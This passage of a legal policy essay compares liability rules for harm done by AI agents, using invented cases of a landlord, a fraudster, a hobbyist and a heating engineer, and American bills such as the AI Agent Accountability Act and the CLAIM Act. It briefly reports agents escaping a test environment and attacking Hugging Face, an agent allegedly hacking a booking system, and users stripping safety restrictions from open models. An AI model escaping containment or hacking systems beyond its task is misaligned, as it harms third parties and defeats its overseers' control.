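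The rule fails most completely when a person runs a model on their own computer. British vehicle law relies on a company that can keep records, send updates and answer to a regulator, but open-weight models may have no such company behind them. 葉 (2026), in *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*, notes that users can also remove these models' safety restrictions. More than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, have urged policymakers not to ban open-weight models, arguing that they widen access to defensive tools and make AI more transparent. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, doubts that they help defenders on balance. Without settling that dispute, a user-in-charge rule can leave people who run their own models under ordinary negligence law, provided they know that they have no special protection.

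### Rival rules

#### Whoever gave the instruction pays

The simplest alternative is to leave responsibility with the person who gave the order. That person chose the task and hoped to benefit, and a victim can usually find them. Companies often argue this way when sued, as OpenAI did against Nippon Life. Ayres and Balkin argue that replacing a human with an AI agent should not reduce the care a person owes. That principle can lead to a similar result for users, though Ayres and Balkin would hold the builders responsible too.

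Htin and Elish warn about blaming the person nearest to a failing machine, and their warnings apply to this rule. The rule would also give the firm no reason to build its temperature lock. The landlord may be unable to pay 250,000 pounds, in which case the victims would bear part of the cost of leaving the lock out.

#### Lawsuits under existing law

The Trump administration prefers to rely on lawsuits under existing law. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September 2026 that safety is best guaranteed when creators are "liable for what they build and generate" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*). David Sacks, who used to lead the White House's AI policy, also argues that existing liability laws work better than new rules. This approach needs no new statute, and courts will apply existing law if Congress does nothing.

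Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, gave senators the best argument for relying on the common law at a hearing on 30 September. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026) quotes him praising it as flexible enough to apply old principles to new situations. The *Wells* and *Haseldine* decisions support him, because English judges worked out sensible rules for door handles and lifts without a statute.

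But Ohm also told the senators that criminal laws requiring intent, such as those on hacking, may not cover AI agents. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, says that for acts that would be crimes if a human committed them, "no one could be liable under current law." The Institute for Law & AI, a research organisation, warned senators that courts may be slow to fill such gaps and that judges can decide only the cases in front of them.

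The administration's position is also inconsistent. Bessent would hold creators liable for what they build, but under the administration's policy framework, as The Fulcrum summarises it, developers should not answer for a third party's misuse of their tools and Congress should avoid open-ended liability. Together, these positions would make creators liable except when someone else misused what they built, so every company will want to describe its customer's mistake as misuse. Eastland (2026), in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, expects conflict over who pays.

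#### The Hawley-Murphy bill on hacking

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, want to close part of this gap with their AI Agent Accountability Act. The bill followed a series of incidents where companies' own agents broke into other systems. In July 2026 OpenAI reported that agents it was testing had escaped their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems, found that about 700 agents carried out the attack, according to Davis Wright Tremaine.

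The bill would amend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American hacking law. 葉 reports that an operator would face civil and criminal liability if it knew that its agent would recklessly cause damage or loss by hacking. A developer would be liable if it knew, or should have known, that its agent could hack and failed to take reasonable precautions. Federal and state attorneys general could bring cases.

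The test for operator liability matters to non-experts. Before the senators released their terms, Roll Call described Hawley's plan as making users liable for "reckless deployment", which a person can commit by ignoring a known risk. A test that requires knowledge of what the agent would do is much more lenient. Under a knowledge test, the Australian whose agent allegedly hacked a fitness class's booking system would probably have a defence if he had been in the United States, because he only asked for a place in the class. The agent's developer would have to explain what precautions it took.

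Several Republicans at the hearing stressed competition with China and resisted new regulation. Another weakness is that the bill covers only hacking, so it would not apply if an agent scalded a tenant through controls that the landlord had connected to it. Targeted News Service records that the senators announced the bill on 1 October, and Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*, reports that they have introduced it. It is not law and, like the RISE and AI LEAD bills, will lapse in early January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

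#### Strict liability for developers

Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat from Massachusetts, would go further. On 7 October she released a discussion draft of the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct Act, or CLAIM Act, for comment, according to Targeted News Service. Stanciuc reports that it would hold developers responsible for harm even if they had taken reasonable care. Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, writes that the bill is meant to make it easier for third parties to sue developers, which is what the tenant needs.

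Weil set out the academic case for strict liability in his 2024 paper *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*. In a negligence case, a court asks whether the company skipped a particular precaution, but is unlikely to ask whether it should have released a system that nobody knew how to make reliably safe. The company can therefore pass the remaining risk on to strangers. Strict liability makes the company pay for that risk, which gives it a reason to find precautions that no court would have thought of. Because some disasters would be too large for any company to pay for, Weil would let courts award punitive damages in smaller cases that came close to one.

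Ohm also urged Congress to adopt strict liability for AI developers. The Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns for AI safety, proposes a narrower model bill that would apply only when the most powerful AI systems cause catastrophic harm. It argues that victims cannot prove carelessness when the evidence is inside a laboratory, and that developers use contracts to push liability onto small businesses that cannot test the model. The landlord's tenant has the first problem and the building-software firm may have the second, but the bill would help neither because a single scald is not catastrophic harm.

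Soder and colleagues acknowledge the usual objection that strict liability will discourage useful products, especially from small companies, but find little conclusive evidence for it. The landlord's case raises a more specific problem. A model company that pays for every scald has a reason to improve its model, but it cannot inspect the pipes, whereas the firm can ask about them and the landlord can run a tap. Strict liability would work well only if the model company could recover money from a careless firm or user, which would bring back the dispute about fault after the tenant had been paid. A strict rule for developers therefore resembles the British insurance scheme more than it first appears to.

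### Four users under five rules

The landlord is a sympathetic defendant, so a rule that suits the landlord may not suit anyone else. Three other invented users each test the rule in a different way.

- A fraudster who cannot program tells a coding agent to build a website selling concert tickets he does not have. He later says he did not understand what the agent had made.
- A hobbyist downloads an open model, runs it on her own computer and asks it to collect race results for her running club. It breaks into a race organiser's server and wipes the data.
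- A heating engineer uses the professional version of the landlord's agent in a block she maintains. She approves a tank temperature of 75 degrees without checking the taps, and the water scalds a tenant.

The table applies the American proposals as if every case had happened in the United States, and assumes that the landlord's agent had the authorisation described above.

| Rule | Landlord | Fraudster | Hobbyist | Engineer |
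|---|---|---|---|---|
| User-in-charge rule for agents | Owes nothing; the firm's insurer pays | No protection | No protection | Insurer pays the tenant, then claims against her |
| Whoever gave the instruction pays | Pays both victims | Pays | Pays | Pays |
| Existing law | Depends on the warnings and settings; the firm probably shares the cost | Liable for fraud | Liable if careless | Probably liable; the firm may share the cost |
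| Hawley-Murphy bill | No effect | No effect unless the agent hacks something | Depends on what she knew; the developer may be liable | No effect |
| Strict liability for developers | Developer pays the victims | Developer may have to pay unless the law excludes deliberate misuse | Developer may have to pay | Developer pays, and may claim against her |

In the landlord's case, the user-in-charge rule and strict liability both get the money to the tenant quickly. The user-in-charge rule puts the burden first on the firm that sold the product, while the CLAIM Act could put it first on the model company, depending on whether its final text counts the firm as a developer. Authorisation might also have prevented the accident, because a regulator would probably have asked about hot water before approving the agent.

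The fraudster's lack of skill does not protect him under the user-in-charge rule, because he did not need to understand software to know that he had no tickets. His original instruction to the agent would show that he knew. A user can credibly plead ignorance of the agent's methods but seldom of his own purpose, and the rule protects only mistakes of method. Strict liability produces its worst result in this case if the statute makes no exception for deliberate misuse, because the developer would have to compensate the buyers for a fraud it did not know about. With an exception, the buyers could claim only against the fraudster, who may have spent their money. The Institute for Law & AI argues that existing law does too little to deter malicious misuse, which is a reason to keep some duty on developers to block obvious frauds.

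The hobbyist is the hardest case. She meant no harm, but the user-in-charge rule doesn't protect her because no company stands behind her agent. Under existing law, the race organiser would have to prove that a careful lay person would have kept the agent away from other people's servers. If the model had never done anything similar, the claim might fail, and the organiser would bear the loss. Strict liability would compensate the organiser by making a developer that gave its model away pay. A second model bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026) treats the developer of a frontier model as its manufacturer unless a third party alters the model substantially and unforeseeably. If the hobbyist had first removed the safety restrictions, the developer would argue that this was a substantial alteration. The organiser would reply that it was foreseeable because people do it to every popular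 open model.

The engineer's case shows why the authorisation should specify the intended user. She could understand the request and knew how to check the taps, so her approval was a real decision, and the professional version could properly rely on it. Existing law reaches much the same result by holding her to the standard of her trade. The RISE bill would go further and protect the developer, which seems too generous if the developer knew that busy engineers approve nearly everything. Under the user-in-charge rule, her insurer could still argue that the firm should have made the agent ask about the taps.
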